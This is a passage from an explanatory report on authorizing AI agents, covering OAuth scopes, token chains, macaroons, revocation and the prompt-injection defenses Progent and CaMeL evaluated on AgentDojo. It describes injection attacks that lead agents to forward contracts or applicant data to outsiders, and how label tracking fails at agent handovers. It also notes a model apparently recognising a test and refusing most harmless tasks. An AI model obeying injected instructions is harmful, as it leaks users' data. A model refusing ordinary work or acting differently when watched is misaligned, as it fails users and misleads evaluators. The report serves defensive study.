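
The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, presents this as a way to handle long tasks whose needs emerge gradually.

But the permissions accumulate, much as they do in Microsoft's Entra. Keeping the earlier scopes preserves the access Ana needs for other operations, but the process has no step for dropping a scope when a task ends. A developer could avoid this by starting a new authorization for each task, though this would mean more consent screens.

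The process also depends on how finely the server's developers have divided their scopes. An MCP client must accept the server's list of the scopes an operation requires, so if one scope covers everything, the assistant will request access to everything. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the authorization rules don't cover servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange data directly with the client. Those servers use whatever credentials someone has stored in their settings.

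### Cross App Access

Usually, when Ana connects her assistant to another company's application, the connection is direct and doesn't involve her employer's login system. Cross App Access puts the login system between them. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft standard, describes the process. It would work as follows for a project-planning tool that employees open through single sign-on.

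1. Ana logs in to the assistant through her employer's login system, which gives the assistant signed proof of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this proof back to the login system and uses token exchange to request access to the planning tool.
3. If company policy allows it, the login system signs a grant that identifies Ana, the assistant and the planning tool's authorization server. The grant has an expiry time, and can also list scopes or the more detailed limits of a rich authorization request.
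4. The assistant presents the grant to the planning tool's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.
5. The assistant uses the token at the planning tool.

Ana sees no consent screen for the planning tool because her employer has already made the decision. Deciding centrally could have helped Vercel too, but only if the company had also blocked the ordinary consent screen. Otherwise, its employee could still have used that screen to approve Context.ai's product.

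The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes Cross App Access as an optional extension. A company's IT or security team can use it to manage access in one place, so employees no longer have to authorize each MCP server themselves (Model Context Protocol, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). Carleton (2026) announced on June 18 that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it (*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*).

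Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents the first implementation, a beta version for Claude that works with Okta's login system. An administrator approves a connector once, and employees in the chosen groups have it when they next log in. The administrator can also block connections that bypass the login system, so employees can't connect that connector in the ordinary way. Anthropic says companies can use shorter-lived tokens because Claude can check with the login system without interrupting anyone. Seven companies supported the feature at launch, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. None of them provides a mail service like Ana's, so her mailbox would still have needed an ordinary grant.

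Cross App Access lets an employer control which users and services an assistant can connect, but it doesn't limit the assistant to one task. The scopes and detailed limits in the grant are optional, and if an administrator approves broad scopes for a whole department, every employee's assistant there gets them. Cross App Access also gives the login system more power, so an intruder who controlled that system could issue grants for any employee, though they could probably already enter the same applications through single sign-on.

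### When one agent calls on another

Ana's assistant may pass part of its work to another agent, for example one that translates suppliers' messages. If the translator uses token exchange to get its own token for the mail service, the token can record both agents:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translator",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" }
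  }
}
```

The outer actor is the translator, which is making the request, and the inner actor is the assistant that called it. Jones and colleagues require the mail service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the assistant, are "informational only".

The assistant's name in the token therefore places no limit on the translator. Suppose the company lets the assistant read only the Suppliers folder but lets the translator read every folder, because it also works for other people. The mail service must not apply the assistant's limit just because the assistant appears in the history. The limit carries over only if the authorization server writes it into the new token's main fields, and Jones and colleagues leave that decision to the server's policy. Under their rule, the mail service needs no policy for each possible sequence of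 agents, and an investigator can still read the history afterward.

Some companies may want to use the history for more than investigations, such as refusing requests that have passed through too many agents. They would then need to know that the history is complete and genuine. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that token exchange has no common rules for preserving or validating this history. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a service can verify it. The draft by McGuinness would give different kinds of tokens a consistent way to describe the actors.

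Chains become harder to check when they cross company boundaries. South explains that the last service has to verify the whole path back to the user, even though the agents along it may belong to organizations with separate login systems. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes a general way to carry identity and authorization information between such systems, and Cross App Access is a specific version of it.

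Token exchange, resource indicators and rich authorization requests are finished standards, but the newer proposals were drafts in 2026. A draft adopted by an IETF working group has more support than an individual draft, which anyone can submit. Each version of a draft expires after at most six months, though the authors can replace it with a new one.

| Draft | Version and date | Type | Expiry date |
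|---|---|---|---|
| Cross App Access | 04, May 21, 2026 | Working group | November 22, 2026 |
| Identity chaining across domains | 14, June 2, 2026 | Working group | December 4, 2026 |
| Common description of actors | 00, April 30, 2026 | Individual | November 1, 2026 |
| Verifiable chains of actors | 01, June 15, 2026 | Individual | December 17, 2026 |
| Confirming a token's intended service | 03, March 2026 | Individual | September 24, 2026 |

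Identity chaining was the closest to becoming a standard. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments on it by May 11, and another version came out three weeks later. Companies that already use Cross App Access may have to change their software if the final standard differs from the draft.

### Tokens that can only lose permissions

South describes two kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the server that issued it. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret with some text to produce a fingerprint that nobody can use to recover the secret.

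1. The mail service has a secret key k. It gives Ana's assistant a token with an identifier n and the fingerprint s₀ = H(k, n).
2. The assistant wants the translator to see only one folder. It adds the restriction "folder = Suppliers" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "folder = Suppliers").
3. It sends the translator the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
4. The translator can restrict the token further before passing it on. To add an expiry time, it computes s₂ = H(s₁, "expires 10:05").
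5. The mail service knows k, so it can repeat these calculations and compare the final fingerprint with the one it received. If they match, it checks that the request obeys every restriction.

To remove the folder restriction, the translator would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. So each agent in the chain can reduce the authority it received but not increase it. Unlike the earlier actors in an OAuth token, the earlier restrictions in a macaroon are binding.

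The assistant still has the unrestricted token, so this protects Ana from the translator but not from the assistant. A misled assistant could also pass on its token without restricting it. A company could prevent both problems by having a separate program restrict the token before the assistant receives it. Anyone with a copy of a macaroon can also use it, unless the service requires proof that the sender holds a particular key.

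Revocation is also difficult, and South finds no clear way to cancel a chain of such tokens immediately when a user withdraws the first agent's access. In this example, the mail service could refuse every token with the identifier n, because it issued the original and checks every copy. Cancellation is harder when many services check tokens independently, because each service must be notified. South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, so that a late cancellation does less harm.

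Separate tokens cannot enforce a limit on their combined use. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others and allows each to buy one. Together they buy two items, though each stays within its own limit. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Even a system built on tokens that agents can restrict on their own may therefore need a central server for some limits.

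### Can software choose the permissions?

Someone still has to decide that Ana's task needs one folder and one recipient, and she is unlikely to write this out each time. Zhou and Zhang describe several recent attempts to automate the choice. El Helou and colleagues issue tokens with scopes chosen by how closely their meaning matches the task. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. CAPMAS matches scopes to the task and then puts them into macaroons, so later agents in the chain can't add to them. If the first selection was too broad, however, the macaroon still includes permissions the task doesn't need.

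If an automatic selector grants too little authority, the assistant gets stuck and Ana notices. She probably won't notice if it grants too much, because the assistant still finishes the job. A test that only measures completed tasks would count that error as a success. Zhou and Zhang compare how these selectors work and what they depend on, but do not report how often the selectors choose wrongly.

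Even a fairly accurate selector could often get the full set wrong. If it decides correctly on each scope 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 14 of Gmail's scopes right about 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). Real errors would probably not be independent, and some would matter much more than others. For example, wrongly allowing the assistant to send mail is a worse mistake than wrongly allowing it to see message headers.

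The selector also needs a safe source of information. If it reads the suppliers' messages to find out what the task requires, one of those messages could cause it to grant more authority than the task needs. A system called Conseca avoids this by deriving its rules only from material that someone has designated as trusted, which for Ana's task might be her own request.

An agent can choose the right permissions for a plan that is itself needlessly intrusive, for example because it uses an outside service for work the agent could do itself. Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent first look for an adequate plan that needs only permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. They point out that a test which fixes the plan in advance can't measure whether the agent chooses a less intrusive one.

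### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Researchers disagree about whether OAuth is the right foundation for these limits. The case for extending it is mainly practical. Services already accept OAuth tokens, and token exchange lets a company keep its policy in one place and cancel access more easily. But token exchange also requires the agent to contact the authorization server for each new token, which takes time and fails if the server is unavailable.

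Macaroons and Biscuits belong to the same tradition as the capabilities Hardy came to prefer after the incident at Tymshare. An agent whose only capability is for one folder has no other authority that a stranger could trick it into using. South considers this approach powerful and precise, but says researchers are still working out how to combine it with existing web standards.

Ibrahim and Li object to the fixed contents of OAuth tokens because an employee may want to set conditions, such as letting an agent read her mail only while it operates inside the company network. They would record each delegation and its conditions in a central graph of users, agents and resources. A server would check every request against the graph and allow it only if both the company's existing rules and the delegation permit it. Their benchmarks measure how much time this adds with large synthetic sets of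 rules, but not whether employees would define sensible delegations.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the parties share a server that they all trust and can reach. Ana's company has one in its login system, so extending OAuth is the simpler choice for her assistant. Agents from different companies may have no such server, which strengthens the case for tokens that can be restricted offline. A company can also combine the two by having an authorization server issue the first token and agents restrict it as they pass it on.

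With all of these designs, it is still hard to list in advance the permissions an open-ended task will need. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get as many clicks as possible. Within seconds, the agent could make hundreds of separate requests to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. The analyst could not list these requests beforehand or review each one as it happened.

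But a company can set boundaries without knowing every step an agent will take. Ibrahim and Li would limit which resources an agent can reach instead of listing its operations, and South suggests fixed rules such as a maximum budget. The analyst's agent could then take any action on three named campaigns within a $10,000 budget. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first. Ana's assistant could begin with permission to see only folder names and message headers, find the suppliers' messages, and then request access to the folder that contains them.

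Limits on sending and deleting are easier to set in advance. Ana already knows that the summary should go only to Priya and that the task doesn't require deleting anything. Her company can put both limits into the token before the assistant opens the first message, if the mail service supports them.

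## Do action limits and human approval hold when the agent has been misled?

Software outside the model can stop a misled assistant from sending a contract to a stranger by checking whether the recipient is allowed, regardless of whether the email that misled the assistant was honest. Ana's request often determines the allowed recipients in advance. Protection is harder when a task legitimately depends on what an outsider's message says.

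Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarize messages from suppliers, and one of them contains a prompt injection that leads the assistant to try to forward a contract to an outside address. The assistant's token lets it read mail and send it to anyone, so the mail service would accept the request. Any further check has to happen between the model and the mail service.

### Rules for each action

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between the agent and its tools that compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take. For Ana's task, the list might be:

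```
allow search_mail when group = "suppliers"
allow send_mail   when recipient = "priya"
```

The program refuses any call that no rule allows. Forwarding the contract fails however persuasive the email was, because the program checks only the recipient. The assistant gets an error message with the reason and can still finish the summary.

Ana won't write such rules for every task, so a language model writes them from her request before the agent has read any mail. Some tasks need more permissions later. For example, if she tells the assistant to do whatever Priya's latest message asks, the initial rules can only let it find that message. Progent handles this in four steps.

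1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It sees Ana's request and the call but not the result, so text in an email can't influence this decision.
2. If a change may be necessary, a model proposes new rules, this time with the result in view.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P).
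4. If so, the new rules allow nothing extra and take effect immediately. If not, they need approval from a person or from a setting that someone chose beforehand.

In the second step, an email might cause the model to add an outside address, but the solver would detect the addition. An attacker therefore can't expand the assistant's permissions without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that most research on these defenses uses. The benchmark simulates a workspace with mail, calendar and files, a bank, a travel booking service and a team chat. Each trial combines an ordinary task with an injected instruction that serves an attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and a later version has 949 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injections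 sit inside realistic emails and files, and that a program then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The initial rules, without later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%. The 1.0% comes from a setting that approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, so the solver blocked none of them. The rate was probably low because the model that wrote the rules seldom proposed what the attacker wanted, so it partly reflects that model's judgment. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant, reducing its rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

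Shi and colleagues then tried three attacks on the rule-writing model, again approving every expansion. The success rate rose only slightly, which is encouraging, but the developers of a defense may miss attacks that a determined outsider would find.

Even perfect rules control only what the assistant does, not whether its answers are true. The supplier's message could still make it send Priya a false summary, because the rules allow it to send her summaries. In the AgentDojo test, agents could also use non-sensitive reading tools freely, so the rules mainly limited what they could send or change. The rules don't apply to any built-in tools that bypass the checking program.

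### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It prevents the supplier's message from reaching the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. A privileged model sees Ana's request but none of her mail. It writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
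3. When the plan needs someone to read a message, the interpreter gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the company's rules.

The plan for Ana's task could look like this:

```python
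messages = search_mail(group="suppliers")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these messages", messages)
send_mail(to="priya", body=summary)
```

The injected instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It can distort the summary but can't add a step that forwards the contract, because the privileged model finished the plan before the quarantined model read the message.

Separating the models isn't enough if Ana asks the agent to send the contract to the address in the supplier's latest message. The plan then correctly includes sending it, so an attacker only has to supply the address. In this case, CaMeL relies on the labels. One rule could block any recipient that came from untrusted text, and another could block sending a document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

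Nikolaou and colleagues check some of these rules before the plan runs. They translate it into a map of all the paths it could take and test formulas such as this one, adapted to Ana's mail:

AG(send_mail ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries to write a better plan. This happens before any tool runs, so the assistant has nothing to undo.

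The rule about recipients also blocks the legitimate version of Ana's request, because the supplier's real address comes from an email too. One solution is to look up the address in a directory that the company trusts. Zhou and Zhang distinguish using a directory to identify a recipient Ana has already permitted from following an instruction in a document to copy in someone else. Adding that person would require new permission, which the document's author has no right to give.

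### Where the labels fail

Protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. If Ana's assistant puts its summary into an instruction to a separate mail agent, the mail agent's planner trusts the whole instruction as if Ana had written it, including any text that survived from the supplier's message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three agents asked to summarize information about job applicants for a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database made the last agent also email the information to an outside address.

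Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. All the remaining successes occurred in the handover between agents. None succeeded when agents sent instructions and outside data through separate channels that the receiving planner could tell apart.

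The labels can also miss an influence within a single agent. In CaMeL, outside or secret data may decide which branch of a program runs, and a variable can reveal that choice without carrying the right label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this gap and presents an alternative, with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is correct. The proofs cover how labels spread, but the company still has to assign the initial labels correctly.

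*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) measured the effect of labeling mistakes in a different design, which gives the model short summaries and reference numbers in place of protected documents. When a simulated labeling step missed about 5% of the protected fields, protected values leaked in 44 of 496 attack scenarios. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but find a much larger drop in completed tasks.

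| Test | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Schmid, all of AgentDojo | None | 198 of 629 (31%) | 68 of 97 (70%) |
| Ma and Schmid, all of AgentDojo | Progent | 24 of 629 (4%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| Ma and Schmid, all of AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Ma and Schmid, all of AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
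| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without rules on data | 1 of 240 (0.4%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with rules on data | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 2 of 432 (0.5%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |

Both teams compared CaMeL with a system of their own (Garby and colleagues built the Randori agent), and Ma and Schmid had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to their setup. The banking results come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. But the two teams, working separately, both found that the strictest version of CaMeL completed fewer than 40% of the tasks.

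In the banking test, most of the security came from separating the models. Adding rules on data stopped the only one of 240 attacks that had succeeded, but it also stopped the agent from completing 14 of the 32 tasks it had completed without them. Garby and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the banking attacks need an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so they fail with or without the rules on data. The rules matter for the other third, in which the plan already includes something the attacker can use, such as a payment.

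Randori avoids most of this loss by letting the planner approve a particular piece of outside data for a sensitive action before the planner has seen any outside data. In Ana's case, the planner could allow the contract to be sent to the address in the supplier's latest message. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori exploited this kind of permission. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, an attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers considered it outside what the system was meant to prevent. Ana's assistant cannot use source tracking to detect dishonest instructions in a file she told it to obey.

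CaMeL also makes agents complete fewer tasks when no rules on data are in force, because the privileged model has to plan before it has seen any data. An agent that finds an unexpected reference to a second contract can normally look for that contract, but under CaMeL it can do so only if the plan allowed for that possibility. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

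Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL adapted to such agents, and 6.57 times with an extra layer of checks on what the agent sees. Two attacks that manipulated the contents of the screen still succeeded. Ana's assistant is easier to protect if it uses a mail connector, because the recipient is then a separate field that a program can check.

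### Would the results hold in a real mailbox?

Progent and CaMeL don't depend on the simulation to work. A rule that allows mail only to Priya will work as well in Gmail as in AgentDojo if every message has to pass through the checking program. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because they depend on which tasks and attacks the test includes.

*AgentDojo* acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple, and some recent models resist them without added defenses. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who warn against reading this as immunity because attackers in the Gray Swan competition succeeded against every model. If a model already resists every attack in a test, the test can't show whether adding a defense helps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's actions, so the test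 measures only whether the controls stop it.

Some models may also behave differently because they recognize the test. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the environment with attacks. Its completion rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how often it would refuse Ana's ordinary requests.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a defense that, by the test's count, blocked every attack except one, and that one was a false alarm. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but the test counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted the reviews.

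AgentDojo also misses some real harm because it mainly measures what an agent does to the outside world. Ma and Schmid ran another rule-based defense, DRIFT, on both AgentDojo and AgentLeak, a test that also checks for private data in messages between agents and in shared memory. Attacks on DRIFT succeeded in 2.4% of cases on AgentDojo, but private data leaked in 72% of scenarios on AgentLeak. A company that only checks outgoing mail could miss the contract being copied into a memory that other agents read.

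The most important difference for Ana is that much of her real mail contains instructions she wants the assistant to follow, such as customers' requests for documents or colleagues' requests for changes to a file. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks whose plans change along the way. Defenses that fix the plan in advance are likely to fail more tasks on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo.

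### When should the assistant ask?

If neither Ana's request nor a company rule settles whether an action is acceptable, the assistant can ask her. Current products decide when to ask mainly by the type of action. Claude, for example, asks by default before it sends mail from Gmail but not before it reads or drafts it. Under that default, the assistant would ask Ana to approve both the summary to Priya and the contract to the stranger, even though she has already requested the summary.

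Progent asks the user only when the assistant needs a permission that its current rules don't include. On AgentDojo, this applied to 6% of the proposed rule changes. Progent would let the assistant send the summary to Priya without asking, but it would ask before allowing the outside address. A system that tracks data could also ask when a recipient comes from untrusted text. According to Garby and colleagues, the developers of TypeGuard, another tracking system, suggest asking the user when a rule blocks something useful.

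The checking program should write the question and show Ana the actual recipient and attachment. If the misled model writes it, it may describe the stranger as the supplier's new accountant. The approval must also apply to exactly what she saw. SecureClaw computes a keyed fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the document. A separate program recomputes the fingerprint before sending, and refuses if the request has changed or the approval has already been used.

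In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with human approval, compared with 1.0% when software approved everything. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any rule that added a malicious address. The results show what careful review could achieve, but not how often a busy employee would approve a request without reading it, which is the main uncertainty about this control.

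Frequent false alarms can make human approval less reliable. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied five general safety rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. At least one rule fired in 10 of 46 harmless workspace runs and 19 of 24 harmless banking runs. If Ana gave her assistant 20 workspace tasks a day and each of these alarms became a question, she would see about four unnecessary questions a day, or 1,000 in a working year. A real attack might appear once among them, and by then she would be used to clicking "approve".

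Better rules and remembering the user's answers both reduce the number of approval requests. Zhou and Zhang suggest that one approval could cover several tool calls that carry out the same decision. They also suggest that the request explain what extra access it would give and whether a less intrusive option exists. But a broad approval can bring back the original problem. If Ana approves "send documents to suppliers" for the whole week, a misled assistant may be able to send them the wrong contract without asking again.

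Ana's approval is most useful when she has information that the software lacks. For example, she may recognize that this contract should not go to an address she has never seen. Her approval is a weaker safeguard if the address closely resembles the supplier's, or if the message gives a plausible reason for the change. For such cases, her company could require the assistant to use the address in the company's supplier directory, and have someone telephone the supplier before changing that entry.

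## Who can see an agent's access and switch it off?

If Ana approves the wrong request, or her company stops trusting the assistant, someone has to end the assistant's access. That person first has to know the access exists, and a company may not know when employees connect assistants themselves.

### What each step stops

Changing the password, most people's first reaction, is a poor way to cut off an assistant's access. The table is based on Google's and Microsoft's documentation and covers an assistant that runs on its vendor's server and has a grant to access Ana's work account.

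| Step | What it stops | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Change Ana's password | Logins with the old password and, at Google, refresh tokens that cover Gmail | At Google, refresh tokens that cover only other services, such as Drive; at Microsoft, the assistant's refresh token |
| Sign Ana out in her browser | That browser session and any agent working in it | The assistant's tokens |
| Revoke the refresh token | New access tokens | The current access token, possibly until it expires |
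| Remove the grant | New tokens, unless Ana approves the assistant again | The current access token, possibly until it expires, and copies of what the assistant has read |

So Trend Micro's warning that OAuth tokens survive a password change doesn't apply to Gmail. At Microsoft, changing the password cancels tokens that a program on Ana's laptop obtained with the old password, but not tokens issued to an application that authenticates with its own secret, such as a vendor's server.

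Microsoft also gives administrators a command to revoke a user's sessions. If an administrator runs it for Ana, it cancels the refresh tokens of all her applications as well as her browser sessions, so she has to log in again everywhere. Removing the grant affects only the assistant, but Ana can approve the assistant again unless the company blocks it.

None of these steps affects an API key or a service account. If every employee's assistant uses the same key to access the company's wiki, an administrator can cut off Ana's assistant only by replacing the key, which cuts off everyone else's too.

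Ana's session with the assistant's vendor is also separate, and normally only she or the vendor can end it. Abdullahi reports that after Claude sessions were stolen in August, Anthropic signed users out and revoked stolen tokens. A company that can't reach the vendor quickly can still remove the grant at Google, so that whoever has the stolen session can no longer use it to get into Ana's mail.

### Work mail in a personal AI account

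Administrators of Google and Microsoft work accounts can mostly see and revoke the access that employees give to a personal AI account, although some published sources claim they cannot.

Suppose Ana pays for her own Claude subscription, registered to a personal email address, and connects her work Gmail to it. Google issues the tokens for the work account, which her company administers. In Google's admin console, an administrator can see which applications Ana has connected and remove any of them. Google's OAuth log also records that she granted access. Microsoft's Entra lists the applications that employees have approved, and an administrator can revoke the permissions there.

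The claim is right about the Claude end of the connection. The company can't see what Ana's private Claude account has stored, which tasks it runs or who else is signed in to it. It also can't delete mail the account has already copied. Google's log shows the application's name, but the administrator may not be able to tell from that whether the data went to the company's Claude plan or to Ana's own.

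The claim also holds when there is no grant to find. An agent working in Ana's signed-in browser leaves no entry in the list of connected applications, and neither does an assistant connected to a private mailbox to which she forwards her work mail. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, says people commonly give their personal and company credentials to agents. An administrator who finds a short list of connected applications therefore can't conclude that few agents are in use.

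### Deciding what employees may approve

Companies can also stop employees from creating risky grants. Google lets administrators trust an application, block it or limit which data it may use. Administrators also choose a default for applications that nobody has reviewed, which matters most for new products. Vercel's settings apparently allowed its employee to approve Context.ai's suite.

Microsoft offers a similar choice. A company can let employees approve any application, no applications, or only those from verified publishers that request permissions the company considers low-risk. Verification confirms which organization publishes an application, but not how well that organization protects its tokens. In 2025, Microsoft changed its recommended default so that employees could no longer decide on their own to give outside applications access to files and sites.

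A stricter rule does not always affect access that employees have already granted. Microsoft applies a change in these settings only to future approvals, so an administrator who tightens them still has to review what employees have already approved. At Google, restricting a service such as Gmail also cuts off existing applications that the administrator has not marked as trusted, which can break a tool that a department relies on.

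Employees who can't approve an assistant can ask an administrator to do it. If the answer takes weeks, some will let an agent use their browser instead, where the company sees less. NIST expects people using consumer products to keep sharing credentials unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". Employees probably behave the same way, so a company that blocks most assistants should offer at least one approved assistant.

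### Records that separate the agent from the user

An investigator who wants to know why Ana's assistant forwarded a contract may need records from three companies. The login system records who approved the assistant and when. The mail service records which application sent the message. Only the assistant's vendor is likely to have Ana's request, the text the model read and the tool calls it made. If Ana used a personal account, her employer may have no right to the vendor's records.

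Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot plausibly deny having done something. NIST warns that non-repudiation is lost for a user when an agent runs commands under her own account, as many coding agents on laptops do. It considers the problem most serious in areas such as payments and health information. Agents on laptops also make it hard for a company to keep a central list of its agents.

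Some products try to fill this gap on the computer itself. According to Agent Security Index's product directory, *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), BeyondTrust sells software that finds agents on employees' computers and tells their actions apart from the user's. The directory lists its lab assessment of the product as pending, so this describes what the software is meant to do.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a record that others can verify and nobody can alter. Actions are easier to log because a program outside the model can record each tool call, and a misled assistant without access to that record can't change it. Intent is harder because a model's explanation of its own decision may be wrong. The user's original request and any approvals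 are better evidence of intent, and the same program can store them.

A standard for such records is still some way off. Flanagan reports that the IETF meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on tracing how agents use delegated authority. The IETF holds such sessions before deciding whether to set up a working group.

### When Ana leaves the company

On Ana's last day, an administrator disables her account in the company's login system. The system then stops letting her log in and stops issuing tokens to applications that act for her, but other kinds of agent access can remain.

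| What Ana leaves behind | Why it can survive | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| An account at a service outside single sign-on | The service doesn't know that she has left | That service's administrator |
| An API key she created for an agent | The key may not be linked to her account | Whoever manages the key |
| An agent with its own service account | It doesn't depend on her login | The agent's new owner |
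| Work mail stored in her personal AI account | The company doesn't control that account | Ana or the vendor |

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others, partly solves the first problem. Booth and colleagues are considering it for agents too, since a company could use it to cancel an agent's identity in several places at once. It works only with services that support it, and it does not authenticate anyone or control what they may do.

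The opposite problem occurs when colleagues depend on an agent that Ana built. If the agent reads the department's mail through her grant, it stops when the administrator disables her account. A manager may then ask to keep the account open for a few weeks, which would also keep Ana's access active. A company can avoid this by giving any shared agent its own identity and a named owner, and naming a new owner before the old one leaves.

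### How fast can access end?

An access token normally works until it expires, because many services check only its signature and contents, without checking the login system for changes. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets its login system, Entra, notify a service of a change before the token expires.

1. An administrator revokes all of Ana's refresh tokens.
2. Entra sends this event to Exchange, Microsoft's mail service.
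3. The assistant asks Exchange for mail, using an access token that has not yet expired.
4. Exchange refuses and sends the assistant back to Entra for a new token.
5. Entra refuses too, because the assistant's refresh token no longer works.

Everywan, a company blog, lists the five events that set off this process in Microsoft's documentation:

- The company deletes or disables the user's account.
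- Someone changes or resets the user's password.
- The company turns on multi-factor login for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high-risk.

An infected laptop is not on this list, as Everywan points out. It can trigger the process only if Microsoft's risk detection raises Ana's risk rating. This is a serious gap because infostealers often copy sessions.

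The list also has no event for the company withdrawing one application's grant. All five events concern Ana, so an administrator who wants to stop the assistant within minutes may have to revoke access for everything she uses. A password change is on the list but may do little to stop the assistant, because it can still use its refresh token to get a new access token.

Microsoft says the response can take up to 15 minutes. At five messages a second, a thief could download 4,500 messages in that time, a quarter of what a one-hour token allows. Because this response is faster, Microsoft issues access tokens that last up to 28 hours to programs that support the system. This improves security when one of the five events occurs, but otherwise a thief could use a copied token for much longer than an hour.

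Continuous access evaluation connects Entra mainly with Microsoft's own services. The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation completed in 2025, is a standard way for different companies to exchange security events. A receiver, such as the assistant's vendor, subscribes to events from a sender, such as the login system Ana's company uses. The sender signs each event, so the receiver can check where it came from. Two companion standards define the events.

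| Event | Typical sender | What the receiver might do |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The company's login system | End its own session for Ana |
| Credential changed | The company's login system | Require a new login |
| Device no longer meets company rules | The system that manages laptops | Refuse requests from that laptop |
| Account disabled | The company's login system | Close the account and cancel its tokens |

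If the company's security software detects the infection, the third event could close the gap that Everywan describes. Google's Cross-Account Protection service uses the same family of standards, and can tell an application's developer that Google has ended a user's sessions or revoked her tokens. The vendor of Ana's assistant could then delete its copies of the tokens and cancel her scheduled tasks.

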